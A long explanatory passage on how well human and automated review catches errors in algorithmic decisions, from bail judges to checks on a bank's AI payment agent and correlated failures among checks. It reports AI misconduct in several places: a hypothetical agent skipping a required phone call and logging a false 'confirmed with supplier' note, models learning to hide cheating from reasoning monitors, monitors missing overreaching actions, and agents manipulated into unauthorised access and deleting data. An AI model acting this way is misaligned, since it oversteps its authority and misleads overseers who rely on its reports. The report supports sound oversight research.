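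A judge may override the algorithm because they disagree with it about who is risky or because they are willing to accept more risk. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, as Kleinberg's team had done in New York. They could use the records of more lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

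Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin. On average, judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%.

The successful judges were no more experienced than the others and had similar political affiliations, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, such as details of the charges, and the difference in their success seems to come from how they used it. In a survey, the successful ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated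 case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

Bail suits this kind of measurement because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges may legitimately weigh other aims in sentencing, so a similar gap would be harder to interpret. Field evidence is often weaker than this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites an analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias.

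Other research on detention suggests that a recommendation affects people apart from any information it contains. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even when the predicted risk stayed the same. This may be because judges who follow a recommendation have less to fear if the decision turns out badly.

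A change in the tool is dangerous when reviewers don't fully correct for it. In June 2017, a risk tool that US immigration officers used stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool made that recommendation much more often. Supervisors then became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone, which partly cancelled the officers' small correction.

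### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides contrary evidence. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

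For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of details of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and examined decisions on 11,802 reports to see whether the workers had noticed the errors.

Workers could, to some extent, tell when the screen was wrong. They investigated 66% of the cases that it labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that it labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. The results of home visits support their judgement. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the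 others in that range.

The workers paid some attention to the tool. They investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory before it was introduced, and 71% of mandatory cases afterwards. They also followed the score more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which Green and Chen's participants mostly failed to do.

The study is limited as evidence for human review. Most of the errors were small, and workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases, though some of these may have warranted investigation for reasons outside the score. The researchers also did not test whether workers made better decisions than a correctly working tool would have made alone, the test that most bail judges failed.

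The two studies are compatible because they involved different kinds of error. In Allegheny, the fault removed facts that a worker could still find in the family's record. The bail algorithm used correct data, and its errors were forecasts that later proved wrong, which a judge could not have checked against any record. Human review therefore seems better suited to catching data faults than to improving a sound model's predictions. It won't reliably catch even data faults when staff follow the same mistaken method as the software, as Michigan's fraud investigators did when they averaged people's wages.

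### What the successful reviewers had

The best-supported way for reviewers to improve on a model is to use information from outside it. Allegheny's workers heard the call and could read the original records. The successful judges made good use of facts the algorithm did not consider. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which AI predictions improved radiologists' decisions only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background. An officer who sees only the model's score and the data that produced it has little to add. But access to outside information is not enough, since the unsuccessful judges had much the same information as the successful ones.

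The time reviewers have probably matters, though the field studies did not vary it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that Allegheny's workers had time to inspect the records, and they cite earlier research in which time pressure made people rely more on automated advice. If a bank allows its officers two minutes for each review, they can probably do little more than approve the automated decision.

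Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. Allegheny's workers closed many cases that the screen had marked as mandatory, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Immigration supervisors, by contrast, became more likely to reverse officers who disagreed with the tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a system should not hurt a reviewer's career, for example when reviewers have a target for the number of cases they complete. But authority alone does little for accuracy, since most bail judges used it badly despite having about as much as any reviewer could.

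Experience may have helped the Allegheny workers, who had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether people hired later would do as well. This is another reason, besides the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, for the bank to have its officers decide some applications unaided.

Feedback does not always improve decisions. It seemed to help the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, who caught more hidden errors after they saw the results of their first tasks. But in Green and Chen's experiment it made forecasts worse. After learning the first outcome, participants gave more extreme answers, including far more estimates of 0%. A programmer can study the mistake in a failed program, but a loan with a 20% risk of default may default even if the loan officer made no mistake. Lenders should therefore show officers results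 over hundreds of loans, or an auditor's opinion of individual decisions, rather than each default as it happens.

Making people accountable has also had mixed results. Pilots who felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried to create that feeling experimentally. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that the heavy pressure of elections mainly made judges follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their earlier behavior soon after the vote. Pressure can evidently change how often people agree with a machine without making them better at choosing when to agree.

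Having reviewers decide before they see the model's answer is the most promising change to the procedure itself. It produced the best forecasts in both of Green and Chen's tasks, and much less racial disparity. But an officer who must decide independently on every application needs almost as much time as one with no model, so a bank might reserve this procedure for refusals or for a random sample.

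### Green's case against relying on review

Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as protection in itself. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human input.

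Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and most of the evidence suggests they don't. Policies that require meaningful human input tend to set conditions like California's on the reviewer's authority, understanding and use of other information. But judges can already disagree with algorithms, explanations sometimes make people trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persists after training.

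Some guidance warns that if reviewers agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as fully automated. This gives an organisation a reason to want more overrides, whether or not they are right. If the bank's model is right 90% of the time and officers feel they must reverse 20% of its decisions, at least half of those overrides will be wrong, however good the officers are.

Green also sees a contradiction in how courts justify review. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But if the score never changes sentences, it can't improve them. Green argues more broadly that the promise of review makes people comfortable with flawed systems and shifts blame from the leaders who chose those systems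 to junior staff.

Green proposes replacing these rules with a two-stage test that a government agency must pass before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The agency must first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task, and provide evidence that it improves people's decisions and that any planned human oversight works. It must then publish this justification and get approval through a democratic review. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides to be acceptable.

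### The reply from defenders of review

De-Arteaga and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from Allegheny. They argue that technical faults are always possible, so organisations should design systems that help people notice and correct errors. They also doubt that trials can show in advance whether people will catch errors, because people may behave differently when a real child is at risk. Nobody could ethically have given hotline workers false scores to test their response, and the county learned how they would respond only because of an accident.

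This is a fair objection to demanding conclusive proof, but an agency could test its reviewers on old cases with errors deliberately added. Green's second stage is harder to apply to a private bank, which has no obvious public body to approve its lending model.

Defenders of review can also argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure, because review partly protects against a breakdown. The overconfident officer in the earlier example overrides the model only when sure, and is right in 85% of those cases. While the model works, the officer lowers accuracy from 90% to 87.5%. If the model breaks and gets half its decisions wrong, the same officer raises accuracy from 50% to 67.5%. On these figures, review improves overall accuracy only if the model is broken more than an eighth of the time.

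That trade-off is poor for a stable system but good just after a failure. In the earlier example of a bad update, one wrong decision in a random audit raised the chance that the model was broken to 53%. The bank would then have good reason to introduce review, and to relax it once engineers found the cause. The calculation assumes that officers still judge each file on its merits when the model breaks. Allegheny's workers partly did, but the immigration officers adjusted very little when their tool changed.

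Because a few judges beat the algorithm and most did not, Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule about discretion will suit everyone. The aim should be to learn from the most skilled people and, where that fails, to constrain the least skilled.

A bank can find out which loan officers improve its decisions by auditing their overrides, because a reviewer changes the outcome only by overriding. Suppose auditors check 100 of one officer's overrides against the bank's lending standard and find that 60 were right. The officer has corrected 60 errors and introduced 40, a net gain of 20 correct decisions, though that could still just about be luck. An officer with only 35 right would have made the bank's decisions worse, and the bank could reasonably require a second opinion before that officer's next override takes effect.

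## Automated systems that check decisions

Software can check every decision, usually for much less than another officer would cost. It compares each decision with a reference, such as a written rule, past decisions, another model's answer or a log of how the decision was made. The choice of reference largely determines which errors the software can catch.

Suppose the imaginary bank also uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A cleaning contractor normally charges about $9,000 a month. A thief takes over the contractor's mailbox and uses it to send the bank an invoice for $9,400, with a request to pay into a new account that belongs to the thief. The bank's policy is to phone a supplier, on a number already on file, before changing its account details. The agent replies to the email instead and gets a "yes". It then updates the supplier's record, writes "new details confirmed with supplier"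 in its notes and prepares the payment.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule passes or blocks the payment based on a few facts, such as the amount, the payee and the invoice number. Pre-trade limits on share orders work the same way. The thief's invoice passes all three of the bank's rules, which send payments of $10,000 or more to a manager, reject payees who are not approved suppliers and reject any invoice number the bank has already paid.

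Another rule compares the account on the payment with the account on the supplier's record. The payment passes this check too, because the agent has already changed the record. The rule would catch the fraud only if it used the record from before the agent's edit.

Rules take little computing power, give the same answer every time and are easy for an auditor to read. But someone has to anticipate a problem before writing a rule for it. A rule that held the first payment to any new account would have stopped the thief, though it would also hold payments to every honest supplier that changed banks.

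### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector compares each new payment with past ones and scores how unusual it is. If a contractor's invoices average $9,000 with a standard deviation of $300, an invoice for $9,400 is only 1.3 standard deviations above average. About one invoice in eleven would be at least that high, so the amount alone raises no concern.

If only 40 of a bank's last 10,000 payments went to a new account for an existing supplier, a detector that uses this information would probably flag another such payment, even if nobody had thought of mailbox theft. Similarly, a detector could have flagged Knight Capital's sudden burst of orders without any information about the old code that caused it.

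However, unusual decisions are often correct, and perhaps 39 of those 40 changes of account were honest. A worse problem is that detectors miss errors that are common enough to look normal. A detector fitted to Robodebt's own records would not have flagged a debt based on averaged income. Detectors also become less reliable when circumstances change. If the bank takes over a competitor and pays 300 new suppliers in a week, it may get hundreds of false alerts.

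### A second model

A second model decides the same case, and software compares the two answers. If the second model reads the thief's invoice and the updated record, it will choose the same account as the agent, and the bank will learn nothing from their agreement. If it uses last year's payment records instead, it will choose the old account, and the software will hold the payment because the answers differ.

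The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates financial regulators internationally, makes the same point about comparing models. Comparison helps most when the models use different data or methods, since similar models may share errors.

A disagreement between the two models also doesn't show which one is wrong. If the second model is less accurate overall, letting it overrule the first every time would make the bank's decisions worse, as with a loan officer's overrides.

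More sophisticated models do not always perform better. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business but postponed using it after finding that it did not consistently beat the simpler model already in use. A bank that does replace an older model could keep it running in the background to check the new one, since the older model was built differently and costs little to run.

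### A language model that reads the log

A language model can read the bank's policy and the agent's log, which includes the email, the agent's actions and its notes, and return a verdict with a written explanation. Here the agent wrote in its notes that the supplier had confirmed the change, but the log contains only a reply to the email requesting the change, and the policy requires a phone call. A good reviewer would hold the payment and explain why. It could catch this breach of policy even if the new account were genuine, when the other checks would have no basis for flagging the payment.

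Automated checking depends on a good log. The Financial Stability Board suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including how the agent interpreted success. It recommends watching especially for signs that an agent has gone beyond its task, such as queries to databases it didn't need.

If the log omits a phone call that did take place, the reviewer raises a false alarm. If the agent's notes are persuasive, the reviewer may accept "confirmed with supplier" without looking for a record of the call. Small changes in wording can also significantly change a language model's output, so the reviewer might approve a payment but reject the same payment when it is described slightly differently.

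### False alarms when errors are rare

As errors become rarer, a larger share of the flags from any of these four checks will be false alarms, as with the bank's check on refusals. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong decisions and flags 5% of correct ones. The table shows the results it would produce for 100,000 decisions.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | False alarms per error caught |
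|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 62 |
| 0.01% | 8 | 5,000 | 625 |

When 1% of decisions are wrong, the check produces about six false alarms for each error it catches. To produce only one false alarm per error caught, it would have to flag just 0.8% of correct decisions and still catch 80% of the errors.

Banks face this problem on a large scale when they screen transactions for money laundering. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for US banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one report for every 25 alerts. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 1,500 people a year.

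The banks' software was not necessarily bad, since the check in the table would do about as badly if one transaction in 385 deserved a report. The figures are only a rough measure of false alarms, because a report records a suspicion, not proof of a crime. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The figures also don't measure how much laundering raised no alert.

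Better models can increase the share of alerts that are worth reporting. Google Cloud said in 2023 that its anti-money-laundering software had helped HSBC find two to four times as much suspicious activity while cutting the number of alerts by more than 60%. Google sells the software, so it has an interest in the result. If 4 in every 100 of the old alerts had been worth reporting, the software would replace those 100 with about 40, of which 8 to 16 would be worth reporting and the rest, still a majority, would be false.

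When an automated reviewer checks every step of an AI agent's task, false alarms become more likely as the number of steps grows. If the reviewer wrongly flags only 0.5% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, a 200-step task with no mistakes has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A reviewer that checks only risky steps, such as a change to a supplier's account, raises fewer false alarms but can miss an error that begins in another step.

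### How accurate AI reviewers are

One of the clearer tests in finance is Project Hertha (2025), by the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England. It used simulated data on 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions, so the researchers knew which accounts were illicit. An AI system with access to payments across many banks helped the banks find 12% more illicit accounts, and 26% more when the criminal patterns were unfamiliar. The gains came from adding this wider view of payments to what each bank already had. Real criminals may behave differently from simulated ones.

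Much of the evidence on language models that review AI agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports tests of a reviewer that decides whether the company's coding agent may go ahead with an action. A quick first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a more careful second look at the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with about 7% for the first stage alone.

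With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The reviewer still did far better than the human testers, who caught only about 14% of dangerous commands in the company's later test, although the two tests used different actions. When the reviewer missed a dangerous action, it had often recognised the danger but found something resembling the user's approval, and did not check whether that approval covered the action. An agent's note that a supplier had "confirmed" its new details could cause the same mistake.

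*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested how well a reviewer could catch a model cheating on programming tasks. The reviewer caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the model in training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. An agent's stated reasons are therefore better evidence when its developer has not rewarded or penalised them in training.

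A bank that buys an agent may not know whether the developer has exposed the model's reasoning to grading pressure. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on a report that Anthropic published in August 2026, lists such exposure among the issues it covers, along with a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources went unmonitored. A reviewer cannot catch errors in work it never receives, so a high test score is weak evidence of how well a company monitors all its agents.

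Outsiders may find it hard to judge from public information how well automated checks work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic risk report in March and thought the report generally represented the evidence clearly. METR was more critical in its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A bank that relies on a supplier's automated checks has good reason to ask for examples of their failures as well as their average scores.

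### The Financial Stability Board's position

In its June 2026 consultation, the Financial Stability Board called real-time human monitoring of AI agents' decisions impractical as the use of agents grows. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them, so detecting mistakes may sometimes require another AI agent or another form of AI.

The consultation lists several forms of human oversight, from approval of every decision to a customer's right to appeal. In one form, which it calls "AI-in-the-loop", AI monitors performance and alerts people, who respond. The Financial Stability Board expects this form to become more useful as firms use AI for more tasks. Firms and individuals remain accountable even if AI does most of the monitoring.

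The draft also proposed limits on agents that handle money, such as requiring human approval for payments above a set value or preventing agents from using payment systems directly. It suggested that firms check for reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations, and called it a misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight.

The final report came out on 15 October. It contains 12 voluntary practices, four on governance and eight on managing AI from development through use, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). One case study describes a large life insurer whose tests showed that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

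The final version emphasizes human oversight more than the draft did. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the final version calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The draft had already suggested approval for high-risk actions, so the change is partly one of emphasis. A trigger based on risk can work much better than one based on value alone. The thief's invoice was below the bank's $10,000 limit, but a change of bank account could itself have triggered a request for approval.

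The draft also suggested that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to Reuters, the final report drops this idea and warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This difference could matter in a case like the supplier payment. A manager who reads "confirmed with supplier" in an experienced clerk's notes can reasonably assume that the clerk made the phone call, but the same words from an agent may mean only that it received a reply.

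Financial firms mostly welcomed the June draft. UK Finance (2026), a trade association, broadly supported it and its aim of matching controls to risk. GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms worldwide, also supported it but asked the regulators not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. It argued that for lower-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts, comparison with other models and independent testing may work well and be easier to sustain than manual reviews that add nothing.

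GFMA's members would have to pay for those reviews, but the experiments on approval fatigue give its argument some support. The argument is weaker as a case for letting firms decide which uses are low-risk. A bank might class an agent that updates supplier records as an internal productivity tool because it doesn't send money, even though a wrong update can misdirect the next payment.

GFMA also noted that AI providers often supply their own safety controls, logs and monitoring tools, which don't work on other providers' systems. A bank that uses agents from three companies may have to build its checks three times, which makes it harder to switch suppliers and raises the risk of a gap in the checks.

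The disagreement is narrower than it may look. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that, before the draft appeared, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop. GFMA's objection concerned lower-risk uses, while the final report's call for more human involvement mainly concerns higher-risk ones.

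### Regulators' own surveillance

Market regulators also use automated checks. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, said in a 2022 episode of its podcast that it uses deep learning, a form of AI that learns patterns from examples, to look for market manipulation. It has to search billions of orders, quotes and trades a day, far more than people could read.

The SEC's Analysis and Detection Center uses software to find patterns such as improbably successful trading across different securities. In 2021 the SEC charged a trader at a Canadian asset manager with trading ahead of the firm's large orders, and said the investigation began in the center.

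This kind of search is difficult because misconduct is rare. If each of a trader's bets has an even chance of success, the chance of winning at least 18 out of 20 is about 1 in 5,000, which looks suspicious for one person. But among a million such traders, about 200 would do it by luck. A longer record helps a great deal, because the chance of winning at least 45 out of 50 is about 2 in a billion. However, waiting for a longer record gives a real cheat more time to trade.

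A false alarm at this stage mainly wastes investigators' time, since the SEC still has to prove its case. But in Michigan, the unemployment agency's software could turn a flag into a fraud finding without an investigator's involvement.

### Umpires under automated review

An automated check can also change the decisions it reviews, because people may decide differently when they expect a machine to correct them. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot, Page and Martin, 2024) studied this in professional tennis. Hawk-Eye, which uses cameras to work out where a ball landed, let players challenge an umpire's call and have it overturned in front of the crowd.

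After Hawk-Eye reviews began, umpires made fewer mistakes overall. But they also became more inclined to call balls in, so they wrongly called fewer good balls out and more bad balls in. Researchers estimate that, under review, umpires cared roughly twice as much about avoiding a wrong "out" call. One plausible reason is that an "out" call stops play, so a mistake is more disruptive and embarrassing.

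The study compares calls before and after the reviews began, so other changes in the game could have contributed. A similar shift could happen in a bank, particularly if an automated check covers only one kind of decision. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 20 applicants a month and wrongly approve 10. The bank starts checking refusals automatically, and the officers become more reluctant to refuse anyone. Wrongful refusals fall to 12, but wrongful approvals rise to 15. Total errors fall from 30 to 27, but if a wrongful approval costs three times as much as a wrongful refusal, the total cost of the errors rises by 14%.

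## When several automated checks fail together

A bank can add a second automated check to catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose the imaginary bank runs two checks on its supplier payments, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If the second check still catches 90% of the wrong payments that the first one missed, only 1% get past both. A third check that caught 90% of the remaining errors would bring the figure down to 0.1%.

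This arithmetic works only if the checks miss errors independently, and they rarely do. An error that gets past one check is often unusually hard to detect or depends on information that neither check has.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

The correlation between two checks' misses, written ρ, is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the checks always miss the same errors. If each check misses a share p of the errors, the share that both miss is:

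p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the rate under independence, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, the rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.037, so 3.7% of wrong payments get past both checks. The bank would get the same rate if the second check copied the first one's result in 30% of cases and worked independently in the rest.

| Correlation | Errors that both checks miss | Errors missed by the first check that the second also misses |
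|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second check still cuts misses from 10% to 3.7%. But a bank that assumed independence would expect fewer than a third of the losses it suffers.

Correlation matters even more when the checks are very good. If two checks each miss one error in 1,000, they would both miss one in a million if they were independent. A correlation of just 0.02, which would be hard to detect, raises that to about 21 in a million.

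To measure the correlation, the bank has to run both checks on the same known errors and count the errors that both miss, because it can't work out the correlation from the two miss rates alone. If it plants 1,000 wrong payments and each check misses 100, it should find about 10 shared misses if the checks fail independently and about 37 if their failures have a correlation of 0.3. With only 100 planted errors, it would expect one shared miss or about four, and chance could easily account for the difference.

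### Why errors coincide

Automated checks can fail together because they share data, as when every check on the thief's invoice reads the supplier record that the agent has already changed. Checks from two different companies can also rely on the same language model, perhaps without the bank's knowledge. Or the checks can share a specification. If the bank's written policy does not mention changes of account, a rule based on the policy and a language model that reads it will have the same gap.

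Errors can coincide even when checks have nothing in common, because some cases are hard for all of them. In a hypothetical payment system, 80% of wrong payments are clumsy, and each check misses 2% of them. The other 20% are skilful forgeries, and each check misses 42% of those, so each check misses 10% overall. If two checks work independently within each group, together they still miss about 3.6% of all wrong payments, nearly all of them forgeries. A third check of the same kind would reduce this to about 1.5%, which is 15 times the 0.1% expected if the checks were independent across all wrong payments.

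Using a different supplier therefore addresses only one of these causes. It doesn't help when both suppliers' products read the same falsified record, and it helps little when nobody can recognise a forgery from the document alone.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. One proposal for making critical software safer was to run several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, and take the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption behind this proposal in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two US universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases.

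The programs were reliable, each failing in about 0.07% of cases on average. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Some of the shared faults involved awkward geometry, such as three points in a straight line, which several students handled wrongly without contact with each other.

The extra versions were still useful. In a further analysis, Knight and Leveson grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer. On average, a group of three failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times. These were small programs written by students in the 1980s, so the exact ratio won't carry over to a bank, but the experiment shows that redundancy can help a great deal and still help far less than it would if failures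 were independent.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Developers train language models on much of the same text, which can lead the models to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One had answers from 71 models to about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

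These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong at the same time, so they are not values of ρ. They matter when software compares two models' answers, because two different wrong answers would still reveal a problem. If both models choose the wrong account for 5% of payments, and choose the same wrong account in 60% of those cases, 3% of all payments go to the wrong account without being flagged. When a decision has only two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a loan, two wrong models always agree, so comparing them never exposes the error.

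The study also suggests how much a bank gains by mixing suppliers. On the leaderboard with 71 models, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, the same developer added nearly 7 points and the same basic architecture nearly 8. Accuracy had a larger effect. On the 71-model leaderboard, agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Using a second developer therefore helps a little, but two of the best models from different companies may share more errors than two mediocre ones.

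Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A bank that bought both would have had little more than a single check.

Leaderboards may exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes, because some of their official answers are wrong. When two models both answer such a question correctly, they are counted as making the same mistake, and these questions make up a larger share of the "errors" of better models. The same doubt applies to a task closer to office work, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. For models of average accuracy from different developers, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, and sharing a developer made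 no clear difference. But an error here meant a difference from a human rating, so if the human was too harsh, two sensible models would seem to err in the same direction.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on AI reviewers. It builds on an existing measure called error consistency, which is based on how often two models are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will match on 82% of cases by chance. If they match on 87.4%, that is 30% of the way from 82% to 100%, so their error consistency is 0.3. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals ρ in the formula above. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

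They then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge. Each tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this was deserved, since models similar to a good judge are often good themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% right against 41%.

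A language model that reads a loan file and decides whether the refusal "looks right" is in much the same position as a judge without an answer key. It will tend to accept mistakes that it would have made itself. A reviewer that checks a log for a phone call is less likely to do this, because it compares the decision with a fact and relies less on its own knowledge. This suggests that a bank can gain more by giving its second check different information than by using a different brand of model.

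Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, and models have improved greatly since. If the trend has continued, the remaining errors overlap more, but there are fewer of them. Two checks that each miss 2% of errors, with a correlation of 0.6, together miss about 1.2%, less than the 3.7% missed by the weaker, less similar pair.

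### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. This created an order worth $444 billion, more than four times the value of Citigroup. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority described the incident when they fined the firm a total of £61.6 million in 2024.

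Citigroup had several layers of protection. Its software blocked $255 billion of the order. For the rest, it displayed a window with 711 warning messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all at once. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges by the time the trader cancelled the order. Share prices in several countries dropped briefly.

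Together, the layers stopped more than 99% of the mistaken order, but Citigroup still sold about 24 times what the trader had intended. The hundreds of warnings added little because they all depended on the same person reading the same window. In the formula, their correlation was close to 1. The gradual selling algorithm, which Citigroup had not built to catch mistakes, probably did more good because it gave the trader time to notice the mistake.

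The regulators criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. A simple limit on the total value of an order, even one set at a hundred times the intended sale, would have stopped this one whether or not anyone read the warnings.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

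The update contained new instructions for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the definition for this type of instruction listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier instruction accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. One of the new instructions required a particular value, so the software tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

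CrowdStrike had a validation tool that inspected each update before release. Like the definition, the tool was written for 21 inputs, so it passed the file. This is a clear case of the shared-specification problem, because the check and the file relied on the same false statement. A more sophisticated tool built from the same definition would have passed the file too.

The company said in its first review that it had released the file because of tests in March, trust in the validation tool and the success of earlier updates of the same type. None of these seemingly separate grounds for confidence could reveal the fault, because the tests and earlier updates had never used the 21st input, and the tool was built on the assumption that this input would be present.

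Running the update on a few real computers would have exposed the fault at once, because the computers would have crashed regardless of what the definition specified. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages and added a check on the number of inputs. If it had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. In June 2026, Breeden cited the outage as an example of how patching can itself cause disruption, and urged authorities to treat simultaneous trouble at many firms as more likely than they have in the past.

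### What extra layers cost

The formula leaves out some effects of adding a layer. The sociologist Charles Perrow described these effects in detail in *Normal Accidents* (1984), as did the political scientist Scott Sagan in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and in a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites.

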